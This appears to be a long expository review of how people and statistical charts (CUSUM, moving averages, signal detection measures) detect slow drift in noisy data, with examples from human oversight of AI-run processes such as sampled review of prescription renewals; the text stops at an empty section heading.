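# How well people notice gradual change in the data they monitor

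## What gradual change is and what noticing it involves

In gradual change, or drift, the underlying level of a process shifts in steps that are small compared with the ordinary scatter of the data. Examples include bearing wear, slow kidney failure and the decline of a fish stock. People who monitor such processes seldom see the underlying level. They have to use readings, counts and reports, which go up and down for many reasons, to judge whether anything has changed. Safety engineers use the term "creeping change", which *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) defines as an accumulation of small changes that often go unnoticed. The paper adds that nobody plans such a change, so nobody carries out a risk assessment for it.

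### An error rate that triples in a year

Suppose an overseer checks 100 outputs of an automated process every week and records the percentage that contain an error. The underlying error rate rises from 2% at the start of January to 6% by the end of December. The weekly figures scatter around the underlying rate by about two points, roughly as much as chance produces in samples of 100. The overseer might record 1, 4, 2, 0 and 3 in the first weeks of the year and 5, 8, 4, 7 and 6 in the last.

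The underlying rate in this example follows a ramp, rising steadily by about 0.08 points a week. If a faulty update had taken the rate from 2% to 6% in a single week in June and left it there, the change would have been a step. Random variation around the underlying level is noise, usually measured by the standard deviation, σ, which is about two points here. One week's movement is therefore about one twenty-sixth of σ. Comparing each week only with the week before gives an overseer almost no evidence of the rise, since the newer figure will be higher about 51% of the time, against 50% if nothing were changing. Over the whole year, the same movement adds up to 2σ. Anyone who compares the average of the first three months with that of the last three should find a gap of about three points, far more than chance would normally produce.

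Real records are often worse than this because their noise is autocorrelated, meaning that each observation tends to resemble the one before it. If a customer with unusually difficult work stays for five weeks, the error rate may stay high for five weeks and then fall back. A run like that looks just like the start of a ramp, so an overseer who has seen several has good reason to wait before concluding that the next one is a ramp. But the same experience makes it easy to dismiss a real ramp as another temporary run.

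How easily an overseer notices a gradual change also depends heavily on the baseline, the level they treat as normal and compare new data with. In December the underlying rate is four points above its January level but only about a third of a point above its average over the previous eight weeks. An overseer who remembers the January figure, or has it written down, therefore has a much larger difference to notice than one who compares new data with recent weeks.

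Other fields use some of these words differently. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) notes a convention that reserves "drift" for gradual change and "shift" for abrupt change. Psychologists who study learning use "regime shift" for a sudden, lasting change in the process that produces the data, and the simplest such change is a step.

### Four ways of failing to notice

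If the overseer has reported nothing by the end of December, at least four different things may have gone wrong.

The change may be too small to see in the data available. At the end of March the underlying rate has risen by one point, half of σ, and the overseer has thirteen noisy figures. No method could reliably tell that record from a flat one. *The Rhythm of Aging* (2025), a study of whether the pace of human ageing changes between generations, states that for a sustained drift to be detectable, it must be large relative to the typical fluctuation and accumulate over a long enough series. Training the overseer would not help in March, but checking 1,000 outputs a week would, because it would cut σ to about 0.6 points.

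Later in the year, a chart of the figures would show the rise fairly plainly, but the overseer may never draw one, or may only glance at whether the latest figure looks roughly usual. The overseer could then see the change but isn't attending to it. A controlled experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), suggests how people miss single faults that they have the means to find. Its 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that raised no alarm. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and some had the evidence but misread it. These were one-off defects, so the experiment doesn't show how people track a level over time.

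An attentive overseer can also miss gradual change by judging the data against a baseline that has moved with it. A rate of 7% in December looks normal next to November's rates of 5% and 6%. Ecologists call this a shifting baseline. It can happen without anyone forgetting the earlier figures, since an overseer who took over in September never saw a rate of 2%. AI systems may have no agreed baseline to begin with. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The gaps it lists in the field include setting performance baselines and setting thresholds for how far a system may depart from them.

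Finally, the overseer may know that the rate has risen from 2% to 6% but now regard 6% as normal. Goff and colleagues describe a fire refuge on an offshore installation so corroded that it could not support its own weight and had to stand on blocks. Whoever put the blocks there had seen the corrosion. Sociologists use the term "normalization of deviance" for an organisation's gradual acceptance of departures from its own standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. Habituation, a weakening response to something met repeatedly, can produce the same acceptance without anyone making a decision.

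The four failures call for different remedies, but a count of missed changes cannot distinguish them because in each case nobody reports the change. To tell them apart, one has to work out what a good statistical detector would have concluded from the same data, and find out where people looked, what they considered normal, and whether they saw the change but did not report it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

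Even the count of missed changes is hard to interpret on its own. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, sorts every judgment into one of four outcomes. NYU's lecture notes *Signal Detection Theory* give the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour in a scan. If there is a tumour, reporting it is a hit and not reporting it is a miss. If there is none, reporting one is a false alarm and not reporting one is a correct rejection.

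In an example with made-up counts, three reviewers each look at 200 records of error rates. Each record covers one year, and half of the records contain a ramp while the other half are flat.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 1.03 | +0.77 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 1.68 | 0 |

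Misses alone are not enough to judge a reviewer, because one who reported a change in every record would miss nothing but would be no help in telling changing records from flat ones. A has the best result of the three on misses and B does very badly, but A also reports a change in 60 of the 100 flat records.

Two numbers separate the ability from the readiness to speak up. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well an observer tells change from no change. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to compute both from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

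d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. For reviewer A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. Reviewer B has the same d′, so A and B are equally good at telling a ramp from a flat record. Their misses differ only because they use different criteria. A reports on slight evidence (negative c), while B reports only on strong evidence (positive c). Reviewer C misses twice as many ramps as A but is better at telling the two kinds of record apart.

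*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people can adjust their criterion to the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms. An overseer whose last three warnings were false alarms that annoyed somebody may well want more evidence before giving a fourth. The overseer would then miss more changes, even with the same eyesight and skill.

False alarms matter more when real change is rare. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 records contain a ramp. With the rates in the table, reviewer A would catch 18 of the 20 but would also report 588 flat records, so only about 3% of A's reports would be right. After a month or two, people would probably start ignoring them.

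The table leaves out time. When data arrive week by week, a report in week 50 counts as a hit and may still come far too late. Detection delay is the time, or number of observations, between the start of a change and the report of it. Research on automatic detectors often gives it beside accuracy. One example is *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020), which tests an algorithm that looks for changes in company process logs. The algorithm was less likely to detect gradual changes than sudden ones, partly because it had to find both the start and the end of the transition. (A "gradual drift" in that work is a stretch between two change points and not quite a ramp.)

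In a ramp, the total number of excess errors grows roughly with the square of the delay in reporting it. If the process in the example produces 10,000 outputs a week, the errors above the January rate total about 700 by the end of March, 2,700 by the end of June and 10,600 by the end of December. Early on, a miss does little harm and the evidence is poor. The harm and the evidence grow together, and a useful overseer reports somewhere in the middle. A lower criterion shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so a delay figure, like a miss rate, is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

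### Why the question arises for AI-run processes

People in charge of AI-run processes often review summaries and samples of many small outputs over long periods, as the overseer in the example does. Utah has set out such an arrangement for AI systems that renew prescriptions. In its pilot with the company Doctronic, a physician at first approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the system proves safe, renewals are reviewed shortly after they are prescribed, and later only a random sample is reviewed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The insurance-services company Healthesystems puts the final sample at 5–10% of renewals a month. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state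 receives monthly reports with counts of accepted and denied requests, rates of agreement between the AI and physicians, and excerpts from a random sample. A second company, Legion, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before it moves to monthly samples, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the terms.

These thresholds test the system at the start. Suppose agreement then slid from 99% to 97% over a year, and each monthly sample held 100 renewals. The reviewer would find an average of one disagreement a month at the start and three at the end, though some months would have none and others four. The system gets the least review during the period when drift would have time to build up. The Doctronic agreement also requires the company to report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of, but those reports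 would come after the harm.

Programmers who work with AI agents are in a loosely similar position. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched their agents at work and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. The logs they could have watched are long and dense and pile up quickly, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In a survey of 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% said they had become less careful about an agent's permission requests over time. The paper notes that this figure is self-reported and probably too low. These studies describe conditions in which people would have to spot a trend, but none of them asked anyone to do so.

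The imaginary overseer in the example could tell which outputs were wrong. But Rao and colleagues report that, for deployed AI systems, correct answers to check against are often late, costly or missing, so there may be no error rate to plot.

### The kinds of evidence

Statistical calculations show how soon a good method could detect a given ramp in given noise. People's performance can be judged against that standard only as far as the assumptions about the noise hold, and the calculations cannot show what a person would do.

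In experiments where participants judge a finished graph, or data that arrive one observation at a time, the experimenter has usually generated the data and so knows whether and when the level changed. Researchers can therefore separate poor judgment from poor data and compute d′, criterion and delay. But participants generally know that they are looking for something, and they look for about an hour with little at stake. Experiments on slowly changing scenes remove the noise, so poor data cannot explain a failure to notice the change. Related work on slowly moving standards is most relevant to moving baselines.

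Simulator studies test attention by having people run machinery while doing other work. Experiments on silent degradation, in which an automated aid becomes less reliable without any alert, also test attention. In both, the changes happen within minutes so that they fit into a session, and it is unclear how well the results apply to changes that take years.

Evidence on changes that take years or decades comes from surveys and field data, in which researchers compare what people of different ages or experience consider normal. Often there are no good measurements of the past to check the answers against. Accident investigations offer the best view of organisations that saw a change and accepted it, because investigators can read the minutes and question the staff. But these investigations start from disasters, so nearly all their cases fall in the table's column of misses. They cannot show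 how many slow changes people caught in time, or how many alarms were false.

Incident reports from AI systems have the same gap, along with a few others. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that usually only unhappy users respond to requests for feedback. A slow decline that never makes the news, and that users get used to, could be absent from both.

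## How soon a slow drift can be detected in principle

Whether someone should have noticed a slow drift depends on when it first became detectable in the data. Suppose a level starts at a known baseline and rises by 0.05σ with each observation, slightly faster than the overseer's error rate, which rose by about 0.04σ a week. The level is 1σ above the baseline after 20 observations and 10σ above it after 200. Assume for now that the noise is normally distributed and has no autocorrelation.

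### How much evidence the data contain

Suppose an observer knows the baseline, the size of the noise, when the ramp would have started and how steep it would be, and only has to decide whether it is there. The best method takes each observation's distance from the baseline, multiplies it by the distance the ramp would have produced at that point, and adds up the products. Later observations therefore count for more. With a slope of s per observation, the sensitivity after n observations is

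d′ = (s/σ) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

In the example, d′ is 0.98 after 10 observations, 2.7 after 20 and 4.9 after 30. If half of all records contained the ramp, this observer would judge about 69% of them correctly after 10 observations, 91% after 20 and 99% after 30. Nobody could do better, so failing to report the ramp by observation 10 is no sign of poor judgment, though failing to report it by observation 40 probably is.

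Much of this sensitivity comes from knowing the baseline. An observer who has to estimate the baseline from the same 20 observations has a d′ of only 1.3 and needs 33 observations to reach 2.7. People who judge a finished graph with no reference line also have to estimate the baseline from the data.

### Comparing recent data with slightly older data

A simple way to look for a rise is to compare the average of the latest 10 observations with the average of the 10 before. On the ramp, each observation is expected to be 0.5σ above the one ten places earlier, so the expected difference between the two averages is also 0.5σ. This is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, which is σ × √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.45σ.

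Waiting longer to compare the windows doesn't make the ramp easier to detect, because the older window rises along with the newer one. An overseer who reports a change whenever the difference exceeds two standard errors has about a 19% chance of catching the ramp in any one comparison, whether at observation 20 or observation 200. With ten separate comparisons over 200 observations, the overseer would catch the ramp at least once about 88% of the time, but would also report a change in 21% of flat records, and the level would have moved 10σ by the end.

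Longer windows make a slow drift much easier to detect. The means of two windows of 20 observations differ by 1σ with a standard error of 0.32σ, so doubling the window length makes the signal 2.8 times as large relative to its noise. Keeping the older window fixed also helps. By observation 40, the mean of the latest 10 observations is about 1.8σ higher than the mean of 10 taken before the drift began, a gap of four standard errors.

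### A baseline that learns

Instead of comparing two windows, an observer may carry a running sense of what is normal and adjust it a little after every observation. The delta rule describes this. If b is the baseline, x the new observation and α the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, then

e(t) = x(t) − b(t−1)

b(t) = b(t−1) + α e(t)

The prediction error e is the surprise, and the baseline moves by a fixed fraction of it. On a ramp without noise, x rises by s each time, so the next error is

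e(t+1) = [x(t) + s] − [b(t−1) + α e(t)] = (1 − α) e(t) + s

The error stops growing when e = (1 − α) e + s, which gives e = s/α. The baseline then rises by αe = s per observation, as fast as the level, so the gap between them stays constant until the ramp ends.

With α = 0.1, the surprise in the example is 0.33σ at observation 10 and 0.44σ at observation 20, and then levels off at 0.5σ. By observation 200 the level has moved 10σ and the baseline 9.5σ. If the level had jumped 10σ at once, the first surprise would have been 10σ, and the surprise would have stayed above 0.5σ for another 28 observations. Noise almost completely hides a surprise of 0.5σ. An observer who reacts only to surprises above 3σ would react about once every 135 observations on the ramp and about once every 580 on a flat record. This matters for judging how well people notice drift because experiments with automated aids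 suggest that people's expectations follow something like a delta rule.

The table compares the two moving baselines with the best possible method, using d′ throughout.

| Observations since the ramp began | Rise in level | Latest 10 against previous 10 | Latest surprise, α = 0.1 | Best possible, baseline known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5σ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1σ | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 2σ | 1.1 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
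| 200 | 10σ | 1.1 | 0.5 | 82 |

An observer whose baseline follows the delta rule could still recover the drift by adding up the surprises, or by writing down where the baseline started. The baseline moves by α times each surprise, so its total movement equals α times the sum of the surprises. Engineers use a version of this method. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* describes a control chart whose centre line moves with the data, and reports that extra tests on the prediction errors improve its ability to detect shifts.

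### The cumulative sum chart

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in the journal *Biometrika* in 1954. According to the Wikipedia article *CUSUM*, this was a few years after the publication of Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding between two hypotheses as data arrive. Page's chart keeps the baseline fixed and adds up departures from it:

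S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

x is measured from the baseline, and the chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit, h. A small allowance, k, is subtracted at each step so that S tends to fall while nothing is wrong. The floor at zero stops S from falling far below zero during a long quiet period, which would delay the alarm for a later drift. The user runs a second sum in the other direction to detect falls.

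With k = 0.5σ and h = 5σ, the noise-free ramp adds nothing to S for the first 10 observations, because the level has not yet risen above k. Observation 11 adds 0.05σ, observation 12 adds 0.10σ, and so on. S reaches 4.55σ at observation 23. At observation 24 it reaches 5.25σ, which exceeds h and sets off the alarm. The level is then 1.2σ above its baseline.

On average, noise makes the alarm go off earlier, because the floor cuts off the sum's downward scatter but not its upward scatter. Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) note in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* that most work on control charts has dealt with steps, although drifts are common in industry. Knoth reproduces their results in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* (ARL is average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm). With k = 0.5σ and a limit of 5.62σ, a drift of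 0.05σ per observation set off the alarm after 21.6 observations on average. The delay would be slightly shorter with a limit of 5σ.

The same results cover slower and faster drifts, and for each one the level at the alarm is the slope multiplied by the average delay.

| Rise per observation | Average observations to CUSUM alarm | Level at the alarm | Delta-rule surprise, α = 0.1, once it levels off |
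|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 14.7 | 1.5σ | 1σ |
| 0.05σ | 21.6 | 1.1σ | 0.5σ |
| 0.01σ | 61.8 | 0.6σ | 0.1σ |
| 0.005σ | 98.6 | 0.5σ | 0.05σ |

A slower drift takes longer to set off the CUSUM, but the level has moved less by then. If an observer's baseline moves with the data, a slower drift can instead carry the level further before it is noticed, or go unnoticed indefinitely, because the observer's surprise at each new value shrinks in proportion to the slope.

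Unlike a moving-baseline method, the CUSUM keeps its baseline fixed and adds up deviations from it. On a ramp, the fixed baseline seems to matter more than the adding up. The control chart that Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924 also has a fixed baseline, but it adds nothing up and raises an alarm only when a single observation is extreme. With an upper limit of 3.09σ, which gives a false alarm about once in 1,000 observations, it would detect the example ramp after about 32 observations on average. That is about 50% longer than the CUSUM takes, but the chart still detects the ramp because the level keeps rising until extreme observations become common.

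Accumulating evidence across observations helps far more when the change stays small. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applies both kinds of chart to records of escalator faults and repairs. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm by the 16th observation, even when set to give a false alarm only about once every 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart raised none, even when set to give a false alarm once every 50.

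### The moving-average chart

S. W. Roberts introduced a chart based on an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) in 1959. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, give its formula as

Z(t) = λ x(t) + (1 − λ) Z(t−1)

They also point out that the moving average equals the previous average plus a fraction λ of the latest error. This is the delta rule, with λ in place of α. A delta-rule observer compares each new observation with the moving average, whereas Roberts's chart compares the moving average with a fixed target and raises an alarm when the two are too far apart.

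On the example ramp, a moving average with λ = 0.1 trails the level by a steady 0.45σ, so at observation 200 it is more than 9.5σ above the target. A limit of about 0.65σ gives one false alarm every 500 observations on average, and without noise the moving average would pass that limit at about observation 21. For delays with noise included, Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* reproduces figures from a 1991 paper by F. F. Gan. For the same slope and false-alarm rate, the average delay was 21.8 observations with λ = 0.242 and 27.5 with λ = 0.676, which gives recent data much more weight.

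Lucas and Saccucci illustrate the moving-average chart with 19 simulated observations, in which the level steps up by about 1σ after the tenth. No value is higher than 2.6σ, so a Shewhart chart raises no alarm. The moving-average chart and a CUSUM both raise one at observation 16. When the charts give false alarms equally often, the Shewhart chart takes 54.6 observations on average to detect such a step, and the moving-average chart takes 10.9. Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between the moving-average chart and the CUSUM. In *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, Srivastava and Wu found the moving-average chart less efficient when the user wants false alarms to be very rare, but this matters much less than the choice of baseline.

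Close attention to each observation matters less than either the baseline used for comparison or a running total of deviations. Suppose one overseer studies every observation but compares it with recent experience, while another enters only every fifth observation in a CUSUM. With the noise-free ramp, the CUSUM still sets off the alarm at its eighth entry, observation 40, when the level has risen by 2σ. At that point the level is 0.5σ above the first overseer's recent experience, and that gap will not grow.

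### False alarms and delay

A one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5σ and h = 5σ gives a false alarm every 931 observations on average, according to tables published by the statistical software company SAS. A two-sided chart, which detects both rises and falls, gives one every 465. On a weekly record, 931 observations is nearly 18 years, but someone monitoring 100 such records with one-sided charts would get a false alarm about every nine weeks.

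Each 1σ the user adds to the limit makes false alarms nearly three times as rare and adds only two observations to the average delay in detecting a step of 1σ. As the limit rises from 4σ to 5σ to 6σ, the interval between false alarms lengthens from 335 to 931 to 2,553 observations, and the average delay grows from 8.4 to 10.4 to 12.4.

The choice of k depends on the size of change the user wants to detect. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend setting k to half the size of the step, so k = 0.5σ suits a step of 1σ. A ramp has no single size, but the exact value of k matters little in the example. Knoth reproduces results for charts with k at 0.25σ, 0.5σ and 0.75σ, with limits adjusted to give each chart the same false alarm rate. Their average delays were between 21.6 and 22.7 observations.

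These intervals hold only if the user knows the baseline exactly. An average of 16 observations has a standard error of 0.25σ, so an estimate 0.25σ too low would not be unusual. The process would then appear to run permanently 0.25σ high, and the false-alarm interval would drop from 931 observations to 142, according to the SAS tables.

Autocorrelation does even more damage, because a run of high readings pushes the sum up as a real change would. According to *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries*, charts designed for independent data give more false alarms on such records. By a standard approximation, the interval between false alarms falls from 931 observations to around 170 if neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.2 that fades with distance. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls to around 30, so an alarm means very little and an overseer could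 reasonably ignore it.

The user can raise the limit or build a model of the autocorrelation into the chart. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) calculates suitable limits for autocorrelated data. In one of its cases, reducing false alarms from one every 50 observations to one every 10,000 lengthened the average delay only from 2.8 observations to 4.1. But the calculation assumes an abrupt change and a known pattern of autocorrelation. People who watch real records often have to guess that pattern from the data, and experiments are needed to show how well they do so.

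### When the normal level itself changes

So far the baseline has been a level the process ought to keep, but many processes have no such level. Customers bring harder work, a hospital takes sicker patients, or a factory changes supplier, and the old figures are no longer the right comparison. If the level moves up by 1σ for a good reason, a CUSUM with the settings above raises an alarm after about 10 observations, and does so again after each restart until someone changes the baseline.

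A moving baseline can be the best choice for such a process. In *Evidence Accumulation and Change Rate Inference in Dynamic Environments*, Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2017) model an ideal observer who must infer the current state of a world that switches states at unknown times. This observer discounts old evidence at a rate that depends on how often the world changes, and has to learn that rate from the same noisy data. The paper cites animals that seem to face similar demands, such as predators that track prey using only the last second of visual information and insect colonies that choose a nest site on evidence hours or days old.

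The delta rule has a similar justification. Suppose the normal level takes a random step up or down before every observation, typically of about 0.1σ. A delta rule with α close to 0.1, the same rule that failed on the ramp, then gives the most accurate running estimate of that level. These random steps are typically twice the size of the ramp's, and the ramp can be distinguished only because all its steps go the same way. After 200 observations, the ramp will have moved 10σ, while the wandering level will typically be about 1.4σ from where it started. To tell them apart, an observer needs a record of the starting point and some idea of how far the level normally wanders.

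The same choice of baseline arises in monitoring AI systems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) uses the CUSUM to look for drift in data, with the mean of "in-distribution" data (the kind the model is supposed to handle) as the baseline. This works as long as those data remain a fair standard.

A common compromise is to keep a fixed baseline and update it occasionally, but frequent updates make it act like a moving baseline. If someone resets the example chart's baseline to the current level every 10 observations, the ramp rises by only 0.5σ between resets, which equals the allowance k. Without noise, S would then stay at zero however long the drift lasted.

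## Experiments in which people judge a complete graph

A common claim is that people perceive slow drift poorly. They should do best with a complete graph, because they don't have to remember the starting level. Many experiments have tested people with complete graphs, though most of the early ones used sudden steps rather than gradual ramps.

### Judging by eye whether a treatment worked

The early evidence comes from behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology. Researchers in this field chart one person's behaviour before and after a treatment and judge from the graph whether the treatment worked. Some argued that this method was cautious because only large effects would be visible. If so, people should miss many real changes but rarely report one that did not happen.

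Speekenbrink, Twyman and Harvey (2012), in *Change detection under autocorrelation*, describe two tests of this idea. One, by Jones, Weinrott and Vaught in 1978, compared people's judgments of real records with a statistical analysis of the same records. People missed 48% of the changes that the analysis found, and reported a change in 33% of the records where it found none. But the records were so short that the analysis would have missed many real changes, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

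Matyas and Greenwood avoided this problem in 1990 by simulating the records, so they knew which ones contained a change. Their participants missed about 10% of the changes but typically reported a change in more than 40% of the records that had none. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.5, which means the participants could tell records with a change from records without one fairly well, but reported a change on slight evidence.

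The design of the experiment probably caused some of those false alarms. Four of the five possible answers described a change, and each condition used only one graph. A common statistical test also detects a change in the graph with the most false alarms (84%). In the autocorrelated records, the formula made the level climb over the first few observations even if the treatment had no effect.

Later experimenters corrected these faults and still found many false alarms. They showed 50 adults graphs of a child's aggressive behaviour over 20 days, with a change of classroom after the tenth. Half the graphs contained a step of 1σ. Participants first practised on 40 graphs with the answers supplied, and earned money for correct judgments. They reported an effect in 33% of the graphs that had none, and in 49% when the noise had an autocorrelation of 0.3. They marked 9% of the graphs without an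 effect as "definitely an effect", and 20% when the noise was autocorrelated. A statistical test that allowed for autocorrelation gave false alarms on 10% of the graphs in both conditions.

The experimenters measured sensitivity as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen graph with a change higher than a randomly chosen graph without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The adults scored 0.75 without autocorrelation and 0.67 with it. Someone who compared the exact averages before and after the classroom change would in theory score about 0.89 without autocorrelation and 0.79 with it. The adults therefore failed to use much of the information in the graphs, but autocorrelation reduced their scores no more than it would reduce the score of an exact comparison.

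Training made little difference. Nearly all of a second group of 46 graduate students had taken a course on studies of this kind, and the group scored 0.77 and 0.69. Before starting, the students expected to judge 80% of the graphs correctly, but they judged 69% correctly.

### The flood-monitoring experiments

In those graphs, a line marked the date when a change might have happened, but people who monitor a process usually have no such line. Speekenbrink and colleagues left it out when they asked 50 participants to act as trainee flood engineers. Each participant saw 60 graphs, each showing 50 hours of water levels, and decided whether each one contained a lasting rise. Participants knew that half the graphs contained a rise and that it could start anywhere between hour 11 and hour 40. They received no feedback.

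Every rise was a step, and the average step was 8 units, about 3.6 times the standard deviation of the random shock added each hour. The main results are below, with c calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates.

| Autocorrelation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 6% | 2.06 | +0.49 |
| 0.4 | 76% | 11% | 1.90 | +0.26 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 24% | 1.48 | −0.02 |

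False alarms quadrupled as autocorrelation rose, while hits hardly changed. As with control charts, a run of high readings can look like a real change. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, the average of 25 readings is about four and a half times as uncertain as it would be if the same random shocks did not carry over from one reading to the next.

Seventy students then judged records with more complicated autocorrelation, including some that tended to rise and fall in cycles. Hit rates stayed between 68% and 74%, and false alarm rates ranged from 3% to 14%. The cycles did not confuse people, and false alarms were most common when both autocorrelation settings were positive.

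Speekenbrink and colleagues compared these judgments with those of a Bayesian model that allowed for autocorrelation and weighed the evidence for and against a step. Across both experiments, the model detected 92.3% of steps and had a false-alarm rate of 15.8%, for a d′ of about 2.4. Participants' mean d′ was 1.8 in the first experiment and 2.0 in the second. They missed many more steps than the model but averaged fewer false alarms, about 14% in the first experiment and 7% in the second. The model's false alarms also became more common with positive autocorrelation, so some of the participants' errors at an autocorrelation of 0.8 came from records that would mislead almost any observer.

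A simple heuristic fitted the answers better than the Bayesian model did for 47 of the 50 participants in the first experiment and 61 of the 70 in the second. A person using it finds the step that best fits the graph, then reports a change if that step is large compared with the remaining scatter. The heuristic does not account for autocorrelation. Speekenbrink and colleagues interpret the extra false alarms as people relaxing their criterion when the task became harder. But someone who kept the same criterion throughout would also give more false alarms, because flat records with strong autocorrelation contain larger apparent steps.

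These experiments did not include ramps, but the heuristic should work on one if the graph covers enough of it. The best-fitting step on a steady ramp is in the middle and is half as high as the total rise. In the overseer's year of error rates, which rose by 2σ, the average for the second half is about 1σ higher than for the first, a gap of 3.6 standard errors. A person looking for steps would probably report that something had changed, and might mistakenly look for a cause in June.

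### What people expect after seeing other graphs

How readily people report a change also depends on what they have seen before. In *When one graph judgment leads to another*, a 2025 paper on base rates, 91 students judged whether each of three imaginary drugs raised a patient's cholesterol. For each drug, they first saw 18 graphs with the right answers. Depending on the drug, 2, 9 or 16 of these contained an increase. They then judged 108 more graphs without feedback, and half of those contained an increase for every drug.

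Students who had seen many increases at the start were much more willing to report one later than those who had seen few. The difference had not faded by the end of the 108 graphs, though the students' ability to tell the graphs apart had hardly changed. A second experiment with 81 students gave much the same result. An overseer who learns the job during a year with few changes might similarly demand too much evidence of a change later, particularly if nobody confirms which of the later records contained a real one.

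Strong positive autocorrelation made these graphs harder to judge too. Students' scores fell from 0.84 to 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5, while comparing the averages before and after the drug scored 0.79 on the autocorrelated graphs. Unlike the flood engineers, students became slightly less ready to report an increase when the graphs were autocorrelated. This may be because the graphs marked the day the drug was started. Random wandering after a fixed date goes down as often as up, but someone who can choose the date can pick the most convincing rise.

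### Judging whether a trend goes up or down

Experiments with real trends suggest that people are good at seeing them. Dehaene and Ciccione (2021), in *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?*, showed adults noisy scatterplots for as little as a tenth of a second. Participants could judge whether the points were rising or falling, fit a line to them and extend it beyond the data. Their judgments closely followed the t-value that a statistician would use to test the trend,

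t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of points and r is the correlation between their horizontal and vertical positions. A steeper slope, less noise or more points all increase t.

In *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the up-or-down task online with 3,943 people. Answers again followed the t-value, and people took no longer to judge graphs with 66 points than graphs with 6. The same pattern appeared, with much less precision, in 27 six-year-olds and in 87 Himba people in Namibia, most of whom had no schooling.

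The average curve from the online experiment gives a rough idea of how people might judge a graph of the overseer's error rates after a brief look, if the noise had no autocorrelation.

| Record shown | Typical t-value | People answering "up" |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 0.5 | about 60% |
| January to June | 1.5 | about 76% |
| The whole year | 4.2 | about 96% |

Most of the failure to see the rise in March comes from the data, and by December most people would see it. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general claim that people cannot perceive slow drift. But participants had to choose between up and down, so the experiment did not measure how often people would report a trend in a flat record. It also did not test autocorrelated noise, which can itself produce convincing trends.

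Dehaene and Ciccione found that people systematically judge the slope to be too steep. Ordinary regression minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. People's lines matched Deming regression better, which minimises the squared distances at right angles to the line and always gives a steeper slope when the points are scattered. Dehaene (2025), in *La perception des graphiques*, links this bias to how people see the main axis of an object. On this account, a viewer treats the cloud of points as a single tilted shape. For someone watching a record over time, the bias would make a drift look faster than it is.

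A few unusual points can also distort the judgment. Ciccione, Dehaene and Dehaene (2022), in *Outlier Detection and Rejection in Scatterplots*, added up to four outliers to graphs of 18 points. People's estimates of the trend shifted towards the outliers even when they were told to ignore them. In another experiment, participants first reported whether there were any outliers. The outliers they detected still affected the lines they drew, unless those points were very far from the rest. A few unusually good weeks near the end of a record could therefore hide part of a slow decline, even from someone who knows those weeks were unusual.

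### Line graphs, colour strips and other formats

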